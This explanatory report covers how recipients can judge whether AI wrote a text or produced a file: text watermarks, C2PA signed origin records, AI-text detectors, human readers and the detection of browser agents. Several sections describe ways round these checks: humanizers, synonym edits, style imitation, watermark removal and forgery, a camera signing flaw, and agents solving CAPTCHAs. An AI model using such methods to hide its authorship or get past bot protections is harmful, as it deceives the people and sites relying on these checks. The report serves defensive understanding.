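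OpenAI keeps the detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, which OpenAI considers case by case. Abu-Fadel (2026) suggests in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom might qualify.

Neither company's criteria clearly cover a council that wants to check a resident's email, so for now most recipients can't run the check.

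### How length and editing affect detection

OpenAI has published the most useful figures for a recipient, because they cover short passages and edited text. All of them use a target false positive rate of 1%. On text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, as we would expect, because mathematics leaves a model less choice of words.

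Editing has a larger effect. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% of unedited passages. The rate fell to 66% after the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after they replaced 25%.

Detection falls so steeply because each word's number depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. If the function uses the four preceding words and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the words are unchanged and still follow four unchanged words. A resident who rewrites only the first paragraph weakens the watermark much less, because the other paragraphs keep nearly all of their signal. OpenAI's synonym test is therefore a better guide to text that someone has reworked throughout than to text with a new opening.

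A resident who edits a draft to sound more natural may weaken the watermark without knowing it exists. Others may try to remove it, and researchers at ETH Zürich showed in 2024 that people can tamper with text watermarks. Forgery, in which someone makes text appear to carry a company's watermark, matters more when a recipient wants to use a detected watermark as evidence against a person. Few people would forge a watermark in a complaint about bins, but someone might do so to discredit a journalist or a student.

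### Interpreting a hit

A hit means the company's model probably processed at least some of the text. The watermark depends on a secret key, so a hit is stronger evidence than a resemblance to AI prose. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to match a watermark by accident. Detectors without a key have to rely on resemblance to AI prose.

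The mark doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Xiang Li warns against using textGrain to estimate the proportions of human and AI writing in a passage. If a resident writes a complaint in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark even though the facts, the argument and the decision to complain all came from the resident. EU law doesn't require companies to mark translations, but Anthropic's watermark covers them.

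Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text can trigger a hit even if Claude only proofread it. In its explanation of the method, Anthropic adds that correcting a few commas and spellings will often change too little to register. A hit after proofreading is therefore more likely if Claude changed much of the wording.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user. If a detector finds a watermark, it's unlikely that a person wrote the text without AI. But the result can't show whether a person used AI or an autonomous agent acted alone, because Claude's text carries the same kind of mark whether a person pastes it into an email or an agent sends it.

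The recipient also needs to check whose words are in the sample. Suppose the council uses Claude to draft its replies, and the resident answers one without using AI, leaving the council's message quoted underneath. If the council submits the whole email to the detector, the quoted text may cause a positive result. The council should submit only the resident's new text, even though a shorter sample is harder to test.

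False positives add up when a recipient checks a text with several companies' detectors. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, about 3% of those texts will be flagged by at least one. A stricter threshold reduces this problem but makes each detector miss more watermarked text.

### Interpreting a miss

Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one, because it has many possible causes. The text may have come from another company's model, an unmarked product, or a model that had no watermark at the time. For example, Claude's text from the first half of 2026 should carry no watermark. The text may also be too short, or someone may have edited it.

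Suppose a council gets access to OpenAI's detector and checks 1,000 emails of about 150 words each. AI wrote half of them, and 200 of those 500 carry OpenAI's watermark. (These shares are invented for the example.) At OpenAI's rates for unedited text:

- The detector flags 160 of the 200 marked emails.
- It wrongly finds a watermark in 8 of the other 800, about 3 of which came from other AI models.
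- About 163 of the 168 flagged emails, or 97%, are AI-written.
- Of the 832 unflagged emails, AI wrote about 337, or 41%.

The probability that AI wrote an email rises from 50% to 97% if the detector flags it, but falls only to 41% if it doesn't. If the senders had changed a quarter of the words throughout, the detector would catch at most about 34 of the watermarked emails, based on its 17% detection rate for the longer test passages. The probability that AI wrote an unflagged email would then be about 48%.

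Failing to find a watermark is more informative when someone has made a specific claim about where a text came from. Suppose the owner of an account in the EU says that ChatGPT wrote a 300-word post with its watermark active, and that nobody has edited the post since. If that is true and the subject allows as much choice of words as psychology does, the detector should find a watermark about 95% of the time. Finding none would be a good reason to doubt the claim, although a different model could still have written the post.

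## Checking the signed origin records of images and other files

The resident might attach a photo of the overflowing bins to the complaint. An image file can carry an *origin record*, which is signed metadata listing what made or edited the file. The main format is Content Credentials, from an industry standards body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists support for common image, video and audio formats, PDFs and Office documents, so a complaint letter sent as a PDF could carry a record too.

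### What a record contains

Each record has three parts, according to C2PA (2025). *Assertions* are statements about the file, the *claim* connects them to a signer, and the *signature* makes later changes detectable. Every record must include two assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and can identify an action as the work of an AI system. The other ties the record to the file, usually through a *hash*, a short value that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents and that changes if even one pixel does.

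The camera or program signs the record with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to a signer, such as OpenAI, just as certificates identify websites. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

To check a file, software does three things:

1. It recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record.
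2. It uses the public key to test whether anyone has changed the record since signing.
3. It checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list.

None of these steps tests whether the assertions are true. A false statement with a good signature passes all three.

### One photo from camera to platform

Suppose the resident takes the photo with a Google Pixel 10, which signs its pictures. The resident crops it in an editing program and posts it to a neighbourhood group, and a council officer downloads it from there.

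| Stage | What the file carries | What a checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Original from the phone | The camera's record | A camera capture, with the signer's name and a matching hash |
| Cropped in an editor that supports C2PA | A new record from the editor, with the camera's record inside | A crop of a photo whose own record the editor had checked |
| Cropped in an editor that ignores C2PA | The old record, if the editor keeps it | A hash that no longer matches |
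| Downloaded from a platform that strips metadata | No record | "No Content Credentials found" |

At the second stage, the checker can't repeat the test on the original photo because the uncropped pixels are usually no longer in the file. It has to rely on the result the editing program stored when it opened the photo. C2PA also allows gaps in the history. If the resident crops the photo in an unsupported program and then opens it in a supported one, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop too.

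The officer learns nothing from the check because they have only the last copy. The council would do better to ask the resident for the original file, since a screenshot or resized copy can also lose the record.

### Valid, broken and missing records

The free public Verify tool distinguishes "valid" records from "trusted" ones. A valid record is intact, but its signer may not be on the trust list. Anyone can create their own certificate and sign a valid record, so a recipient should look for "trusted".

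A trusted record of AI generation is strong evidence that an AI tool made the image. A trusted record of camera capture is good evidence that a camera took the picture, though the camera could have photographed an AI-generated image on a screen.

A recipient can't rely on the statements in a broken record, but the break is weak evidence of forgery. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a July 2026 crawl of 6,845 web images that found two broken records. One had an expired certificate. The other belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a website's delivery network re-encodes the image.

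Images usually have no signed origin record. The same crawl found records in only 15 images, or 0.22%, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and no camera maker had signed any. Records are so rare that a missing one is almost no evidence of whether a photo is real. A missing record matters more if the resident claims to have sent the untouched original from a phone that signs every picture.

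C2PA gives inconsistent advice about files without records. Its explainer says people should assume nothing about a file's trustworthiness from the lack of a record, while its July 2026 guidance recommends treating files with missing or invalid records "cautiously". The explainer's advice fits the crawl results better.

### Why AI companies add a watermark

Because records are easy to lose, some AI companies also put a watermark in the image itself. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would also carry the image version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. It extended the watermark to supported audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, although the record carries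 more detail.

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested one from Meta that hides a 256-bit number. A detector reading an unmarked image should get about half of the bits right by chance, so they required a 75% match. If each bit were a coin toss, that threshold would be 8 standard deviations above the chance average. The short text passages in the previous section contained much less evidence for a detector to use.

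OpenAI's public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks for both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. A file can have one without the other. For example, a sample response in OpenAI's developer documentation lists a trusted C2PA record but no SynthID watermark for an image. Finding either mark means that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file, but doesn't prove that they created all of its contents. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

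Watermarks can fail too. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), cites methods that remove image watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

A watermark can also hold a reference number for finding a stored copy of a lost record. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and searches for similar images. They found that high confidence requires either a valid record in the file or a watermark that leads to a stored record. In both cases, the hash must match the file exactly. A screenshot would fail that test because its data differ from the original's. The watermark might still help an investigator find the original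 record, but it wouldn't show that the screenshot was unaltered.

Checking an image's watermark along with its signed origin record can expose a misleading record. Nemecek and colleagues gave watermarked AI images valid records that mentioned only ordinary editing, which was possible because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI generation. A combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images. However, the researchers signed the records with their own certificate, so a tool that checks for a trusted signer could have flagged them without the watermark.

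### How often platforms label AI images

Most people see images on platforms and never open a checking tool, so they depend on the platform to read the record and display a label. Indicator tested platforms' labelling in October 2025 with 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%).

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 on more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

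Part of the problem is that companies write and read different metadata. According to IPTC, Meta's AI tool used an older unsigned metadata field instead of a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite, so it missed everything from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version of the C2PA record.

These audits count visible labels, which don't reliably show whether platforms keep the records. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. So an unlabelled image may still have a record in the downloaded file, and checking takes little effort.

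### False and misleading records

The best-documented false record came from a Nikon camera. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in how the camera handled multiple exposures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the signing service and told users it would cancel the certificates, but checking tools didn't look for cancelled certificates by default.

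The problem persisted into 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that one Adobe tool still reported the signature on a Z6 III image as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Their security analysis also found that an attacker could replace a record's timestamp without detection. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the signature didn't cover the location data, so someone could make a photo of bins in another town appear to come from the resident's street. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

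A record can also mislead without containing anything false. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real news photo and uses an AI tool to change a minor detail. The new record accurately lists an AI edit, but if a platform shows only an "AI" label, the whole photo looks fake. They recommend showing the original and marking the edited area. A recipient who sees only the label should open the full record before dismissing the photo.

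### Criticisms and C2PA's replies

C2PA doesn't dispute that uptake is limited. It points out that the standard is optional, free to use and open to organisations of any size. Its certification programme opened in June 2025 and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. Camera owners may still have to pay, as PhotoWorkout, a photography site, reports that Canon charges a subscription for its signing service on two professional models. Uptake may rise in 2028, when California's AI Transparency Act will require makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state to offer origin data as an option.

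Privacy is a harder problem because a record that reveals a photographer's name or location may put them in danger. C2PA replies that records don't have to identify anyone and that users can redact details. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, objects that the companies building the products could override those protections. Allowing redaction can also weaken security. The standard lets a camera leave location data outside the signature so that people can remove it later, but this also allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to change the data undetected. They propose additional signatures that would allow redaction without this weakness.

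Critics also question how much the trust list is worth. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examines the source code. C2PA says that companies must provide evidence that they meet its security requirements, and that each certificate records the product's security level.

C2PA said in September 2025 that signers can address cancelled and expired certificates by adding proof of a certificate's status and a trusted timestamp, either at signing or later. The timestamp can keep a record valid after its certificate expires. But the status information protects recipients only if their tools check it, and the Nikon case shows that some tools don't.

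### What a record leaves out about the sender

Even a record without these faults describes only the file. Its signer is usually the company behind the camera or software, not the person who used it. *Identity Assertion*, an optional extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets a named person or organisation add a separate signature. That signature connects them to the file but doesn't show who sent it, because anyone with a copy can send it.

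A trusted record on the bin photo would be good evidence that a phone camera took it. But an agent with access to the resident's photo library could have chosen the same photo, attached it and sent the complaint, and the record would be identical. A resident could also write the complaint unaided and attach an AI-generated picture of the bins.

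## Judging from the writing itself whether AI wrote a text

An AI-text detector judges from wording alone whether AI wrote a text. Unlike a watermark check, it needs no secret key, so anyone can use it, and it can cover text from any company's model. The council could run the bin complaint through one today. But a detector measures only how closely the wording resembles AI prose, and some people write that way themselves.

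### How detectors work

One type of detector measures how predictable a text is, because language models tend to write words that a language model would expect. The detector uses its own language model to calculate the probability of each word given the words before it. If the typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1 in 5, the text has a *perplexity* of 5, the same as if each word had been one of five equally likely options. A perplexity of 20 means the words were much harder to predict, which suggests that a person wrote them.

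The simplest version, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI. Other versions also measure how much the predictability varies through the text. Both kinds can be wrong, because legal phrases and simple, correct English are predictable whoever writes them, and a user can make AI prose less predictable by asking for an unusual style.

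The other type is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples. The best-known is Pangram, from a company of the same name. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes the training:

1. The developers collect texts written by people.
2. For each one, they ask a language model for a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length.
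3. They train the network to tell the two sets apart.
4. They run it on a much larger pool of human texts, find the ones it wrongly flags, and add those to the training set along with new mirrors.

In an example of a mirror from *DAMAGE* (2025), the original is a review, and the prompt asks for another review of the same business with the same star rating and word count. Because the subject and length match, the network has to learn from differences in the writing. Step 4 concentrates the training on human prose that looks like AI writing, which should reduce false positives.

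It can be hard to tell from outside whether a detector measures perplexity or is a trained neural network. The research group Epoch AI says that GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on perplexity and its variation, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes GPTZero as a trained neural network.

### Error rates and capping false positives

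In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of a 2019 model. They used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and had four AI models write a matching passage for each. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

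| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged, long / short | AI text missed, long / short | AI text missed after the humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% / up to 0.8% | 0% / up to 2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | up to 0.3% / up to 2.2% | up to 0.6% / up to 4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | up to 0.5% / up to 2.4% | up to 3.2% / up to 7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 53–69% / 31–52% | 0.5–22% / 17–51% | 15–95% |

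The long passages are excerpts from novels and résumés, averaging about 800 to 1,000 words. The short ones are product and restaurant reviews, averaging about 80 to 130 words, about as long as many complaint emails. The ranges cover different genres and AI models, and the last column covers passages of all lengths.

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they then tested. With one fixed threshold in the middle of the scale, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed at most 3% from any model. Pangram also flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

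On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human text as AI-written, depending on the genre. It missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's very short news passages, though that figure seems to be based on only nine passages. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages this short.

Jabarian and Imas propose first setting a cap on the share of human text that a detector may wrongly flag, then comparing how much AI text each detector misses within that cap. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 3% of AI text. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed all AI text, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold they tried and could only meet the cap by flagging nothing. Pangram missed less than 0.4% under either cap. A university that might expel a student needs a much stricter cap than a council that only wants to estimate how many of its emails are AI-written.

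### New models, imitation and rewriting

Epoch AI repeated this kind of test on newer models, using the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI text written from a basic prompt.

AI detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked it to write something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. So someone who pastes a few old emails into a chatbot and asks it to "write it like me" has a fair chance of avoiding detection without any special tool.

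Detectors can also miss text from new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that soon after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram classified 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human. Pangram did much better after an update in May.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. The study had 23 model versions reduce human abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Pangram has since replaced that version.

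They also trained their own detectors. One trained only on output from Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Separate detectors for each of the 23 versions together caught nearly everything, but wrongly flagged 12% of human-written abstracts.

A flag from a good detector is therefore much more informative than a clean result. Even for Muse-Glimmer, Pangram was about 1,000 times more likely to flag an AI rewrite than a human abstract, though this estimate is based on only one false flag and the true ratio could be below 200. A clean result was 80% as likely for a Muse-Glimmer rewrite as for a human abstract, so it hardly changed the odds that AI wrote the text.

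### Asking a chatbot

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best chatbots now recognise AI-written text as well as trained detectors do. Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, because GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and costs $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram costs $376. In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Asking a chatbot would have been a poor method a year or two earlier, but these results support it for the best models.

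Chatbots can also suggest which company's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which could help a recipient choose whose watermark detector to try. It was right for only 20% of texts by other developers' models, and it usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

Language models can sometimes name the writer. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, from one comment and without searching the web. This ability might help show whether posts from a well-known writer's account are in that writer's own words, but it also threatens anyone who needs to stay anonymous. It would rarely help with someone who has published little. Opus 5.5 couldn't name the writer of any of the 91 stories by unknown authors.

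### How well people can tell

Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing, but most are not. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes a study that paid people to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing judged an initial batch of 60. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

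Five readers who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI-written articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. Their majority vote was correct for all but one of the 300 articles, including those researchers had asked a model to disguise.

The inexperienced readers took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. The experienced ones recognised formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic endings and the particular words that models overuse. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

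A single expert can still miss most of a model's articles. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those from a newer model, o1-pro, because the reader took informal wording as a sign of human writing. The same reader caught none of o1-pro's disguised articles. Each reader costs $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10, which a literary prize could afford but a council checking its whole inbox could not.

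A live conversation gives the recipient a chance to ask questions, but a few minutes may not be enough to tell whether the other party is an AI. In experiments reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system, then said which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, but chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time.

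*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the AI for a person. Longer conversations may help people recognize an AI, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Neither tested the much stronger models available in late 2026.

### Disputed verdicts in 2026

In July 2026 the American essayist Freddie deBoer responded to a reader who had accused him of using AI in an old post. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) recounts that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words 100% AI with high confidence, but rated the whole 5,000-word essay containing it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too.

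These results can't all be right. They show that a score depends on what surrounds the words, so whoever chooses the excerpt can influence the verdict. A very low false positive rate doesn't prevent this. Suppose a columnist has published 1,000 essays of that length, which contain about 16,000 passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags one passage in 10,000, a determined critic could expect to find one or two false positives. Testing the whole text avoids that problem but can miss a short AI-written section. deBoer found that Pangram would pass AI text as human when it was placed inside human text.

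deBoer also points out a common misreading. The percentage is Pangram's estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. It is not the probability that AI was involved.

In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged "The Blue Fighter", a story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. According to *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), Pangram rated the whole story as AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life.

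The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that the prize's chair criticised The Atlantic for publishing before anyone had investigated properly. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the Atlantic article, replied that Pangram's internal research showed its detector was rarely wrong.

The organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and had an independent forensic investigator examine the drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page lists four draft documents representing up to 27 hours of work. On 11 November the organisers said they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. They didn't say why Pangram might have flagged the story, but drafts and interviews are better evidence of how someone wrote a story than a score based on its final wording.

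The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, used the case to explain why a detector's reported accuracy can't settle a particular accusation. Accuracy depends on the mix of texts in the test, and the rate of false positives is meaningless without the rate of missed AI text, and vice versa. A program that always answered "human" would never accuse anyone falsely, but it would miss all AI text. Bender criticises Pangram for publishing some results that cover only missed AI text and others that cover only false positives. One of the latter reported no false positives in 25,996 student essays, and Bender argues that such perfect results often point to a flaw in the test.

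Independent tests answer part of this criticism. Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno each measured both kinds of error together, and still found almost no false positives for Pangram. But their rates are averages over particular collections of text. When AI wrote few of the entries for a prize, even a small rise in the false positive rate makes a much larger share of the flags wrong, so a judge needs to know whether the published rate holds for the kind of writing in dispute.

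### Are detectors biased against African and non-native writers?

An essay in The Pan African Review argues that AI's fluency comes from people, so nobody should have to write badly to prove they are human. There is some evidence that detectors can mistake polished or non-native writing for AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research that found detectors flagged non-native English writers more often, and that professional editing changed how often writing was flagged. False positives are a particular risk with detectors that measure how predictable a text is, since people writing in a second language may rely on common words.

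By contrast, Pangram reported that its detector produced no false positives in any group of students. The 25,996 student essays included work by English learners and by students of different ethnicities.

*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes another test, in which the blogger Cremieux ran articles from The Pan African Review through Pangram. It flagged none of the 150 articles from before 2024. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine.

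If Pangram wrongly flagged 10% of such articles, the chance of it flagging none of the 150 would be less than one in a million. If it wrongly flagged 1%, the chance would be about 22%. So the test rules out a large bias against that magazine's style, but the false positive rate could still be many times the 1 in 10,000 that Pangram reports in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. We would expect the rise after 2024 if some contributors had started using AI. These results don't show how Pangram performs on African fiction, the subject of the Caine Prize dispute.

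Accusations can be biased even if a detector isn't. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite. If critics mostly test the work of Black authors, those authors will receive most of the false accusations, even if the detector's error rate is the same for everyone. An organisation can avoid this by testing every entry or none.

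### Could AI text become impossible to detect?

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection has a mathematical limit. Suppose we know how likely a person and an AI model each are to produce every possible text. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of texts. A detector's flagged texts are one such set, so:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

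If the distance is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of AI texts. If it is zero, no detector can do better than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a small difference adds up over a longer sample. Suppose some feature of style appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, independently each time. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector that looks for this feature would catch:

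- about 1% of AI texts from one sentence
- a little over a third from 100 sentences
- about 95% from 400 sentences

Both arguments are correct, and which one matters depends on the case. An investigator with hundreds of posts from one account might detect a slight difference, provided the same writer or model produced most of them. The council has only one short email, which is probably too little text for that. If a model's writing matched human writing exactly, no amount of text would distinguish them.

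So far, default AI prose has not become harder to recognise. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the best general models' accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The limit matters more when someone deliberately reduces the difference between AI and human prose, as Epoch AI did by asking models to imitate particular authors.

### Mixed text, and who decided to send it

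Text that mixes human and AI writing is the hardest to judge, partly because people disagree about how to label it. In one of the test collections used by Desai and colleagues, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The researchers counted those texts as AI prose, while Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if AI has edited it more than a certain amount. A text can also contain too little AI wording to detect, or a person can rewrite an AI draft so heavily that few traces of it remain.

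Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of all the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully AI ones, but only 81% of the texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* reports that Spero considers AI drafts that people have revised the hardest cases. Spero was responding to the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who disputed Pangram's finding that AI might have written parts of one of his posts. Raymond had discussed the subject with an AI model before writing the post. Spero said the post's bullet points may have inflated the score.

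Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas. This could help identify a resident who types a complaint by hand after a chatbot has supplied the grounds for it. When people had written up an AI's ideas, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Fable 5.2.

Even a perfect judgement of whether AI supplied the ideas and the prose wouldn't distinguish an AI-assisted person from an autonomous agent. As with a watermark, the result would be the same whether a resident asked a chatbot for the complaint and sent it or an agent wrote and sent it alone, because AI supplied the ideas and the prose either way.

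## Telling from a website visit whether software is in control

Suppose the bin complaint arrives through a form on the council's website instead of by email. The council then has evidence that an email wouldn't provide, because a browser has to exchange data with the site before anyone can fill in the form. This evidence may show that software did the clicking and typing, but a resident who pastes in a chatbot's draft by hand will look like any other person.

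Bots account for 30% to 50% of web traffic, according to figures from Cloudflare and Thales, two companies that sell bot protection, cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). That range covers all bots, so it can't be used as a base rate for AI agents. Fayolle and colleagues also left test sites open to uninvited visitors for several months in early 2026. The visitors were mostly crawlers, simple scripts and security scanners, and the researchers found no clear match with any of the six agents in their study.

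### What a site can observe

The first evidence is the visitor's network address. Commercial databases list which addresses belong to data centres, where few residents do their browsing.

The browser then opens an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. Before encryption starts, it sends a greeting listing the encryption methods it supports. Chrome, Firefox and simple scripting tools send different lists, so a site can condense the greeting into a short code and compare it with the codes of known software.

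With each request, the browser also sends HTTP headers, short lines of text that give details such as its name, version and preferred language. Software can put any name there, so sites look for contradictions, such as two headers that name different browsers.

Once the page loads, a script can read browser traits such as screen size, the number of processor cores and the permissions the user has granted. It can also record mouse movements, clicks, scrolls and key presses, and time each one to the millisecond. A *fingerprint* is a set of these technical or behavioural traits that identifies the software behind a visit.

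How much each kind of evidence reveals depends on where the agent runs:

| Evidence | Agent in a company's cloud | Agent in the resident's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Often a data centre's, sometimes an unrelated home's | The resident's |
| TLS greeting | Often distinctive | Usually the same as the resident's |
| Headers and browser traits | Often fixed settings that few people have | Largely the resident's |
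| Mouse, scroll and typing events | The agent's | The agent's |

### How agents do on CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites adopted CAPTCHAs to stop programs from buying up concert tickets, opening fake accounts or copying pages in bulk. 심 (2026), in the Yonhap news agency's *[AI돋보기] AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까*, writes that the early puzzles showed distorted letters. Designers switched to pictures of traffic lights and fire hydrants once software could read the letters.

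Software can now solve many of the picture puzzles too. 심 cites a system from the 2025 USENIX Security conference that solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. In September 2026, 심 reported that an OpenAI developer had used GPT-6 Astra to finish all 48 levels of a browser game based on CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a circle and parking a car. The game doesn't protect any real website, so finishing it shows general ability but not that the model can pass every commercial CAPTCHA.

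Fayolle and colleagues tested products that websites use. In January and February 2026, they sent six agents to nine protected versions of a simple test site, where each agent had to get in and submit a short form. The weakest protection was robots.txt, a file of instructions that crawlers can ignore. Others included Cloudflare's blocking tools, CAPTCHAs from Google and Prosopo, and a puzzle that the visitor's computer had to solve. Two sites combined several protections.

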